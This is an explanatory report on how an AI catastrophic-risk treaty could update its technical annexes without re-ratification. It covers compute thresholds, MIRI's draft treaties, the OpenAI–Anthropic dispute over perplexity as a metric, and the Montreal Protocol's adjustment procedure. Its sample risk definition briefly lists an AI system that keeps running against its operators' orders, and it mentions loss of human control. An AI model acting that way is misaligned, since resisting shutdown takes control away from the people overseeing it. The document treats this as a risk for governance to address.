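# Updating the technical annexes of an AI treaty without ratifying again

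## Treaty annexes, ratification and why AI thresholds go out of date

A technical annex is the part of a treaty, usually printed after the main text, that contains the lists, numbers and measuring methods on which the treaty's duties depend. For example, a chemical weapons treaty obliges states to declare certain chemicals, which are named in an annex. These details go out of date faster than the duties themselves. Changing a treaty is usually slow because each member state has to approve the change at home, often through its legislature. Since the 1940s, negotiators have therefore written treaties that allow an annex to be changed more quickly, without each state ratifying the change. Any such procedure is called a fast-track revision.

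A treaty on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence would badly need a way to update its technical annexes without a new ratification. Its main threshold would probably be the amount of computation used to train a model, and such a threshold can become outdated in less time than states take to ratify a treaty. But faster updates give states less control. A government that lets an annex change without its own ratification may end up bound by a duty it voted against.

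### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds a state only if that state consents. Usually, negotiators first settle a text and states then sign it. Signing most major treaties does not yet bind a state to carry out their duties, but it does create a limited obligation. Under Article 18 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the general rules for treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state takes on the treaty's full duties through ratification, the formal act of accepting the treaty as binding. Domestic law decides who must approve this. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have voted for it. In the United Kingdom, the government must lay the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can vote repeatedly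 to delay ratification.

Even then, the treaty may not take effect. Most treaties set a condition for entry into force, typically a minimum number of ratifications, and until it is met, the main duties bind no state.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, is now taking an AI treaty through these steps. Its ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatures when Albania signed in June 2026, but ratification has been slower. The EU signed on the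 opening day and took twenty months to ratify, which the Council of Europe announced on 15 May 2026. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, still showed no second ratification in late October. Since the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts toward the five but not toward the three. If the four missing ratifications all arrived on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, nearly three years after its adoption.

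### The default rule: an amendment binds those who accept it

Changing a treaty normally means repeating much of the ratification process. If a treaty has no rules of its own for changes, Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply.

Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. That agreement follows the same rules on consent and entry into force as a new treaty, "except in so far as the treaty may otherwise provide" (reprinted in *Session 11 VCLT Articles 39. and 40*). Under Article 40, which covers treaties with many parties, any proposed amendment must be notified to all parties, and all of them may take part in the negotiation. The amendment binds only the states that accept it. A party that doesn't accept it remains bound by the old text, including in its relations with the parties that do. A state that joins the treaty later becomes a party to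 the amended version, unless it says otherwise, and also to the unamended version in its dealings with states that never accepted the change.

Article 41 lets some of the parties agree to change the treaty just among themselves if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor forbids such a change, they may still make it as long as it leaves the other parties' rights and duties intact and does not undercut the purpose of the treaty as a whole. They must tell the other parties about the change.

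Suppose an AI treaty with 40 parties requires a license for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and 25 parties accept an amendment lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. The new threshold then applies between 300 of the 780 pairs of states, and the old one between the other 480. This split defeats the purpose, though it would be tolerable for many other subjects. Computing work moves across borders more easily than a factory does, so a developer who wants to run 9 × 10²⁵ operations without a license can do it in any of the other 15 countries.

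A treaty can replace these default rules with its own. Article 40 of the Vienna Convention applies unless the treaty provides otherwise, and Article 39 makes the same exception for the rules on consent. Drafters can therefore include a fast-track revision clause, and a state that ratifies the treaty consents in advance to changes made under that clause. The law of treaties permits this kind of consent, though people disagree about whether it is good enough as a matter of politics and constitutional law. China is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though the State Department regards many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

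### What an annex is, and five ways to change one

An annex usually has the same legal force as the rest of the treaty, and most treaties say expressly that their annexes form an integral part of the text. Moving a number into an annex therefore does not, by itself, make the number easier to change. If the treaty has no separate rule for amending its annexes, its ordinary amendment procedure applies to them too. If it has no such procedure, Articles 39 and 40 apply. The drafter has to put the number in the annex and also write an easier rule for amending it.

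Governments have used five main kinds of easier rule.

| Route | How the change happens | Whom it binds | Where governments use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding vote | A set majority of the parties adopts the change | Every party, including those that voted against | Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol, on substances that deplete the ozone layer |
| No objection (tacit acceptance) | A proposal takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline | Every party | Technical changes to the annexes of the Chemical Weapons Convention |
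| Non-binding consensus | All participants agree on a new list, so one determined state can block it | Nobody under international law; each government puts the list into its own rules | The Wassenaar Arrangement, on exports of arms and of goods with military uses |
| Delegation to an executive | An executive body adopts the change, and a legislature can veto it | Every member state | Delegated acts of the European Commission |
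| Opt-out | The change takes effect on a set date, and a state may reject it for itself before then | Every party except those that rejected it | International shipping rules and the World Health Organization's health regulations |

The table simplifies what happens in practice. Shipping treaties, for instance, combine tacit acceptance with an opt-out. If enough states object to a change, it is stopped, and if fewer object, it just doesn't bind those that did. Two of the rows also aren't about treaty annexes in the strict sense, since the Wassenaar lists belong to a political arrangement that nobody ratified and a delegated act changes EU legislation. The table includes them because they also involve a technical list that has to keep up with a technology while the states subject to it want some say.

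### Training compute and the trouble with a fixed number

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. (The same letters with a small "s" often mean operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip and is a different thing.) For the common kind of model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

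training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes its prediction, and four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

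A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Lawmakers like compute thresholds because developers can estimate training compute before training starts, inspectors can check it against the chips and electricity used, and small firms are spared rules meant for the largest models.

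But compute measures what went into a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Better algorithms and data produce the same ability with fewer operations. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a finished model work longer on each question, and the small model's compute count may leave out both the large model's training and the extra work during use. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halved every year (a made-up rate), an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it. A fixed threshold can also catch too many models, because ordinary ones grow past it as chips get cheaper, and the regulator then spends its time on models that raise little concern.

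A threshold also depends on the rule for counting computation. A model can fall above or below the threshold depending on whether the total includes later rounds of training or the computation used to generate synthetic training data. An annex would have to include both the counting rule and the number, and both would need revision.

### Where AI agreements stand in December 2026

No treaty in force has an annex of this kind for AI. The Council of Europe describes its Framework Convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Even if the convention were in force, it would not fill this gap, because its 36 articles set no compute threshold and it has no annex. Its parties agree to respect principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy, to provide remedies for people whose rights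 an AI system has harmed, and to assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cover matters of national defense.

The convention lets each party either apply its principles directly to private companies, which train nearly all the largest models, or address the risks by other suitable measures. According to the declarations recorded on Overheid.nl, Norway will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will work through its own AI Act. So any numerical threshold that applies to a European developer will come from EU law, not the convention. Adding a technical annex later would be slow, since an amendment to the convention takes effect only once every party has accepted it. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China.

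The United States and China, where most of the strongest models come from, have been talking to each other instead. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The September meeting produced the most on AI: a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official texts from both governments, which match in substance but give the dialogue different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for the technology, while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House had said that both sides agreed to use the new term. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also used "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety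 channel* (2026), the summit as a whole brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The channel lacks the detail that an annex would supply. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what a notification would contain. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing methods could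 one day become the content of a technical annex, though exchanging practices does not oblige either side to adopt them.

The evidence for the one reported agreement on AI from the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November is thin. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi both wanted humans involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but there is no mention of a military agreement (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

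The Trump administration also opposes global governance of AI. After the September summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump repeated his opposition to global AI regulation in Shenzhen (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The administration would probably resist an ordinary AI treaty, and would probably resist one whose annexes can change without another Senate vote even more strongly. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

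## Deciding which parts of an AI risk definition may be changed quickly

Drafters who set a compute threshold want to prevent some harm. They believe that certain abilities would make the harm possible, and they count operations as a proxy because nobody can measure those abilities before a model exists. Some of this reasoning goes out of date within months and some hardly at all, so the drafters have to decide which parts a fast-track revision may change.

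### Four layers of a sample definition

Suppose an AI treaty defined its subject like this:

> An AI system poses a catastrophic risk if it could cause, or decisively help someone to cause, the deaths of 100,000 people or a lasting loss of human control over a state's government or armed forces. A system poses this risk if it can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks unaided, carry out AI research unaided, or keep running against its operators' orders. States shall presume that a system can do these things if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer proves otherwise in the tests listed in the manual.

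The details are only illustrative, but any workable definition would need something like these layers.

| Layer | In the sample definition | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 100,000 deaths, or a lasting loss of human control | Treaty text |
| Dangerous capabilities | The four abilities | Headings in the treaty text, required level of skill in the annex |
| Measurable proxy | 10²⁵ operations, with the rule for counting them | Annex |
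| Test methods | The tests in the manual | A manual under the annex, which the technical body can change alone |

The definition of harm belongs in the treaty text because its threshold of 100,000 deaths is a political judgment about what is serious enough for a treaty, and no advance in AI can make it obsolete. Legislatures also approve that threshold when they ratify the treaty. If a fast-track revision could lower it to 100, a treaty on catastrophes could become a treaty on product safety without any parliament voting on the change.

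Capabilities are harder to divide between the treaty and its annex. Adding a heading, such as mass political persuasion, would extend the treaty to a subject the ratifying states never discussed, and some would see it as interference in how they govern. The headings should therefore stay in the treaty text, or at least require a much larger majority to change than a number does. The level of skill required under each heading can go in the annex because it depends on current defenses, and a network considered well defended in 2025 may not be considered so in 2027.

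Test methods change fastest. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, describes model testing as an immature science in which changing a prompt can significantly alter a model's score. A technical body should be able to repair a bad test within a week, without asking governments. It may also have to keep the questions secret, since a developer could train a model on published ones, and questions shared with 40 voting governments would be likely to leak.

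The words "unless the developer proves otherwise" also belong in the treaty text, because they determine who loses when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is. Scholefield and colleagues describe two opposite views on who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti, a researcher on AI testing, notes that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology doesn't show that it can help a novice make a weapon. He therefore wants tests strong enough to convince policymakers that a pause is justified, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers supply affirmative evidence of safety. An untested model would be legal under Righetti's approach but not under theirs,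 and that difference matters more than whether the threshold is 10²⁴ or 10²⁵.

Rules in the lower layers are easier to check but reflect less directly the risks that states fear. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on when states should relax a limit on training compute, finds the same tension between accuracy and verifiability. He ranks accuracy first, followed by the preservation of sovereignty, verifiability, and precedent. That order makes sense for a decision that states make once every few years, but verifiability probably has to come first for a number that inspectors apply every week, or each inspection will turn into an argument about risk.

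The most detailed draft treaties come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) reworks much of the same text around a coalition led by the United States and China.

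Both drafts define superintelligence by the harm it could do. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It describes it as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could apply that test to a real system in time. The drafts therefore require states to presume that a developer who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. In practice the limits replace the definition, so anyone with the power to change them can also change what the treaty forbids.

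### Why drafters still count operations

Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by what the finished model can do. They limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and a ban that applies only after a dangerous model exists comes too late. Scholefield and colleagues add that compute is practical to regulate because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase they take from Girish Sastry and others. AI chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find them and governments can withhold them.

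The alternatives to compute are all harder to measure. Parameter count rises with compute but is harder to monitor. Neither training data quality nor model design has a standard measure. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes a threshold that also covers any model its developer expects to outperform GPT-4, but concedes that this part might be hard to enforce.

The main argument against a compute threshold is still that the same ability takes fewer operations every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and others that the number falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, an ability that required 10²⁴ operations would require fewer than 10²² a little over four years later. Progress is also uneven. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary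 progress. Lowering the threshold by a fixed amount each year would not have accounted for that jump.

Another argument is that the compute count leaves out too much. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining (the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text) made up 90 to 99% of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Developers now get much of their improvement from methods that regulators often don't count, including rewarding good reasoning after pretraining. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) warned that lawmakers were relying on ever-larger pretraining just as its gains might be running out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures show that pretraining has kept improving, but the later stages have grown alongside it, and a count that stops at pretraining misses them.

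Drafters who agree to set limits by training compute still disagree about the threshold. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. The units differ as well. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which are calculations on numbers stored with 32 binary digits. Developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so on a literal reading his cap would miss most of the computation. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Both drafts ban training above 10²⁴ operations, but a 16-bit training run could break Scher and colleagues' ban while complying with Miotti's.

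Scholefield and colleagues describe compute thresholds as an "initial filter", a term they borrow from Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, and this seems the right use for them. A compute threshold is good for selecting which developers inspectors should visit but much worse for deciding which models are dangerous, and a treaty that bans every model above a threshold uses it for the second purpose. MIRI's researchers accept this drawback because they consider a threshold set too high far worse than one set too low. They estimate that between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

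### Two ways to get the split wrong

If the treaty text contains too little, whoever controls the annex makes the policy. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* comes close to this. It restricts research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, and a technical division of a new international agency sorts that research into "controlled" and "banned". The division can move the boundary between the two as conditions change, and it can also rewrite the definition of restricted research. Governments must stop all banned research in their jurisdiction and may not assist it by funding, teaching or publishing. A change of definition that no legislature saw when it ratified the treaty could therefore turn a university course into a violation. The article does list five kinds of research, but one is research into any form of AI beyond machine learning, which gives the division broad discretion.

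Finke notes that raising a compute limit high enough amounts to ending the agreement. A body that can raise the limit without restriction can therefore in effect repeal the treaty through the annex, even while every article about preventing catastrophe stays in force. To prevent this, the treaty text has to specify how far the body may change the limit without an amendment.

An annex can also be too narrow to follow the technology. Suppose the treaty text fixes compute as the metric, sets out how to count it, and lets the annex change only the threshold. A developer then trains a small but dangerous model on a large model's outputs, using 10²³ operations. The technical body wants to count the large model's training as well, but it cannot change the counting rule, which is in the treaty text. It can only lower the threshold to 10²³, which covers many harmless models and fails again when the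 next developer needs only 10²².

A completely new kind of AI would be a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a new method needed far fewer chips, their agreement would probably need updating and could become much harder to enforce. A note on the book's website gives the older example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that was among the most advanced AI systems of 2016 and whose training doesn't fit neatly into the stages the treaty's definitions depend on.

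The numbers in an annex depend on one another, so a power to change only one of them can also be too narrow. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip, without monitoring. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, which is why they think small unmonitored clusters are tolerable. If the technical body lowered the training ban from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³, the same chips would reach it in 73 days. The chip limit would have to fall too, and the draft sensibly lets the technical body change both. But the draft already bans further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10²³ operations, so an unmonitored cluster could break that ban within three months.

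Miotti handles the risk of a narrow annex better than most. His Article II says that the thresholds will "initially" depend on compute, and his Article III calls them imperfect proxies that the parties will update, so a later conference could arguably choose another metric. He also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence outright, however much compute they use. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar catch-all, which bans toxic chemicals as weapons whether or not an annex lists them. A catch-all can cover cases that the annex misses, but a court or an inspector must be able to apply its terms, and "human-level" is much vaguer than "toxic".

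### Who can change the limits in the draft treaties

MIRI's two drafts share most of their definitions but differ greatly on which parts can be changed quickly. Under Article XIV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the agency's technical secretariat can change definitions and methods with a majority vote of an executive council. Amending the main text is much harder, because a third of the parties must support considering an amendment and every party must then accept it. If the council recommends the amendment to all the parties, it passes unless one of them rejects it within 90 days.

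Scher and colleagues give nearly all of this power to two governments. Their executive council initially consists of the United States and China and can admit other members. The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of older models above 10²³. Training runs of 10²² operations or more need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. These limits can change in three ways.

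- **Ordinary change.** The technical body changes a definition or a threshold, and either council member can veto it.
- **Emergency change.** The director-general, who heads the technical body, can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.
- **Amendment.** The council changes the main text by its own consensus.

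Suppose that on 1 March the director-general learns of a training method that needs only a third of the usual compute. She can lower the main ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²³ the same day, and every party has to comply. Unless both the United States and China approve the change by 31 March, the threshold returns to 10²⁴. This procedure is fast, and the expiry date prevents an official from making permanent policy alone. But the draft doesn't specify whether she may issue the same change again on 1 April. If she may, the 30-day limit does little to constrain her. Otherwise, either government can restore a threshold that the technical body considers dangerous by not approving the change.

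The ordinary route also has a gap. Article III has the technical body "propose" changes, while Article XIV has it make them, subject to veto. Neither article sets a deadline for the veto, so on one reading a government could cancel a threshold that developers had followed for a year. A clause of this kind needs a date after which governments can no longer veto a change.

The draft lets the council amend the treaty once its own members agree. The council must circulate a proposed amendment to all parties and explain it, and other states may recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. In a treaty with 40 parties, two governments could rewrite the main text for the other 38, which have no vote. Leaving would not help them much, because a state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced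 chips. It also remains exposed to the sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes that the agreement allows against anyone trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on two grounds. The agreement can respond faster when fewer governments have to approve a change, and because the council decides by consensus, neither member can relax the limits alone under short-term pressure. The more likely danger is that both members come under pressure at the same time. Each has AI companies that would gain from a higher limit, and if the two governments agreed to raise it, no other party could stop them. A council of two might be safe enough if both governments always saw mutual restraint on frontier AI as the rational choice, as Martin and Kelly (2026) argue it is for both countries in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance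 (Part I)*. The rule in the book-site draft is slower, but it guards against a joint decision to raise the limit, since any party can block a change to the main text.

The precedents the report cites for this article don't support it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been amended, and its parties adapt it through review conferences every five years. The Biological Weapons Convention also relies on five-yearly reviews, which have produced non-binding measures. States have never used the Outer Space Treaty's amendment clause, preferring to negotiate new treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have an easier procedure for administrative and technical changes, and the report suggests borrowing similar language, but that procedure doesn't cover the main articles. None of the four lets two states amend a treaty for everyone else. Even the United Nations Charter, which gives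 the five permanent members of the Security Council a veto over amendments, requires ratification by two-thirds of all members. The report's commentary says that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires only the council's support.

MIRI has kept working on the text. Its *Summary* (May 2026) describes a current draft that still has fifteen articles and still bases its training thresholds on FLOP.

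Other proposals say less about procedure. Miotti's treaty would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹, and he expects both thresholds to fall as algorithms improve. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. *Taking control* (2023), a related paper by Miotti and Wasil, proposes the same meetings. But neither proposal's article on these meetings includes a voting rule. Without one, the Vienna Convention's default applies, and a lower threshold binds only the states that accept it. Miotti says an international agency would eventually adjust the thresholds, and could lift the ban altogether on compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI safely. However, the treaty only obliges states to negotiate in good faith to create that agency, and until they succeed, the parties have no fast-track procedure for revising the thresholds.

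Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty in which less depends on the compute threshold. Training above it triggers audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could then pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Because the threshold determines only who gets audited, an outdated number does less damage than it would in a ban. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It contains a similar power, which lets the agency pause a training run, or a whole class of them, when monitoring reveals worrying abilities. The drawback is that decisions that used to depend on a number then depend on what counts as "unacceptable" or "worrying". An institute that stops a project worth billions of dollars will have to defend its interpretation, probably against the developer's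 home government.

A framework convention divides the text another way, setting out general duties and institutions in one treaty and leaving specific obligations to later protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, 2024) examines this form for AI. States can reach the first agreement more easily because they don't have to settle any numbers. Updating the numbers later is no easier, though, because a protocol is normally a separate treaty that each state has to ratify. Any fast-track revision procedure has to be written into the protocol itself.

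Finke asks how an agreement should loosen. He surveyed eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. He recommends that an AI limit stay in place for a fixed period while a new organization works out the conditions for safe development, and that states keep a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He also warns against asking an expert council the broadest question, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, because governments weigh the various dangers differently and would see the answer as a limit on their sovereignty. They would more easily accept narrower technical questions. For the same reason, a technical body in charge of an annex will probably keep its authority longer if it estimates how much compute a known ability takes than if it has to say how much risk the world should bear.

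### The dispute over perplexity

All these drafts assume that states will measure compute, at least at first. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different metric, and Anthropic, its main rival, replied within two weeks. Their disagreement suggests how hard it would be for governments to agree on one.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity as a shared metric for comparing developers and setting safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next fragment of a text it hasn't seen before. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss, and a lower figure means better prediction. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

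loss = ln(perplexity)

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures from tests on internal code that the company keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1) by the time OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Because all the progress between those two points fits into such a small interval, an annex that used this metric would have to state its limits to two or three decimal places, and small measurement errors would matter.

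Pachocki proposed that each lab adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. According to The Rupture Brief, their essay named no outside verifier or government overseer.

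The best argument for perplexity is that it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. If a developer finds a way to reach the same perplexity with a third of the compute, a compute threshold no longer covers the model, but a perplexity threshold still does. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called perplexity a good candidate for one such metric. He also quoted a comment from someone at METR, an independent evaluator, who doubted that it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone because it accounts for better algorithms.

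Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to collaborate, and praised loss as a research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss measures only pretraining and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief reports from his post that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference arose after pretraining. Kaplan argued that if states capped pretraining alone, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

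Independent work supports part of this. Patel (2026), summarizing research with three co-authors on forecasting what models can do, writes that loss follows compute very predictably but is only weakly related to the abilities people care about, and that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a given task. The index in Kaplan's comparison has weaknesses too. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the intervals on such indices depend on modelling assumptions, much as they do for IQ. The 15.5-point gap is good evidence that o1 is the stronger model, but not of how much stronger it is, which a legal threshold would need.

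Kaplan also noted that each lab measures loss on its own code, so their figures aren't comparable. A treaty could solve this with a common test text, but some institution would have to write it, keep it out of every developer's training data and run the test inside every lab. A developer can also know how much compute a run will use before it starts, but can only forecast its loss.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had suggested other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a lab divides up its compute. These describe a company rather than a model, so an annex that can only set thresholds for models could not include them, even if they turned out to give the earliest warning.

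Neither company is neutral, because a limit most restricts the lab closest to it, and the choice of metric partly determines which lab that is. Governments would have the same interests on behalf of their own companies. Replacing the metric is therefore more political than changing the number, and should require a stricter voting rule. It should still be possible without ratification, or the annex will be too narrow when compute, or the metric that succeeds it, stops being a useful measure.

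The treaty text can limit this power by listing the qualities that any metric must have. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits, and the list could start with those three requirements. It should also require that the metric cover every stage of training. A model's perplexity on its lab's private code would not qualify, because outsiders can't check it, and neither would a compute count that stops when pretraining ends.

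## Binding every party by vote under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol obliges its parties to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987 under the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (unrelated to the Vienna Convention on treaty law), and it now has 198 parties. Its fast-track revision, called an adjustment, is unusually strong because a vote can tighten the limits on a chemical for every party, including those that voted against, and no party can opt out. A government that can't accept the result can only leave the protocol, which it may do on a year's notice once it has had duties under it for four years.

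### The procedure in Article 2(9)

The rules for adjustments are in Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. They amount to six steps.

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. Article 6 requires an assessment at least every four years, and the parties must base any adjustment on one.
2. The Ozone Secretariat, the protocol's staff in Nairobi, sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
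3. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they may vote as a last resort. The proposal then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
5. The depositary (the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records) notifies all parties of the decision.
6. Six months after that notice, the adjustment binds every party, unless the decision sets another date.

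The procedure therefore takes at least a year from the proposal of an adjustment until it binds the parties. The last six months begin with the depositary's notice, so an adjustment takes effect later if the notice is late. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Executive Director* (1991), the UN circulated the first adjustments on 7 September 1990, ten weeks after the parties had adopted them, and they took effect on 7 March 1991.

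An adjustment can change how much of a listed chemical a party may produce or consume, and by when. It can also change the chemical's global warming potential and its ozone-depleting potential. Ozone-depleting potential compares the damage a kilogram of the chemical does to the ozone layer with the damage from a kilogram of CFC-11, one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The parties can therefore revise both a limit and the weights used to count toward it, but an adjustment cannot change the counting formula, which is in Article 3.

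The Montreal Protocol sets its limits on chemicals in Articles 2A to 2J of the main text, while its annexes list the chemicals and their ozone-depleting or global-warming potentials. The parties can change those limits by vote but need ratification to add a chemical to an annex, the reverse of what most people would expect. A drafter who copies the protocol should pay more attention to the rule for changing each provision than to where the provision appears.

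### Why a double majority replaced a vote weighted by consumption

Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large consumers could block any adjustment. In June 1990 the parties replaced this rule with the double majority in step 4. The new wording is in the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)*. The amendment also created a fund to help developing countries comply.

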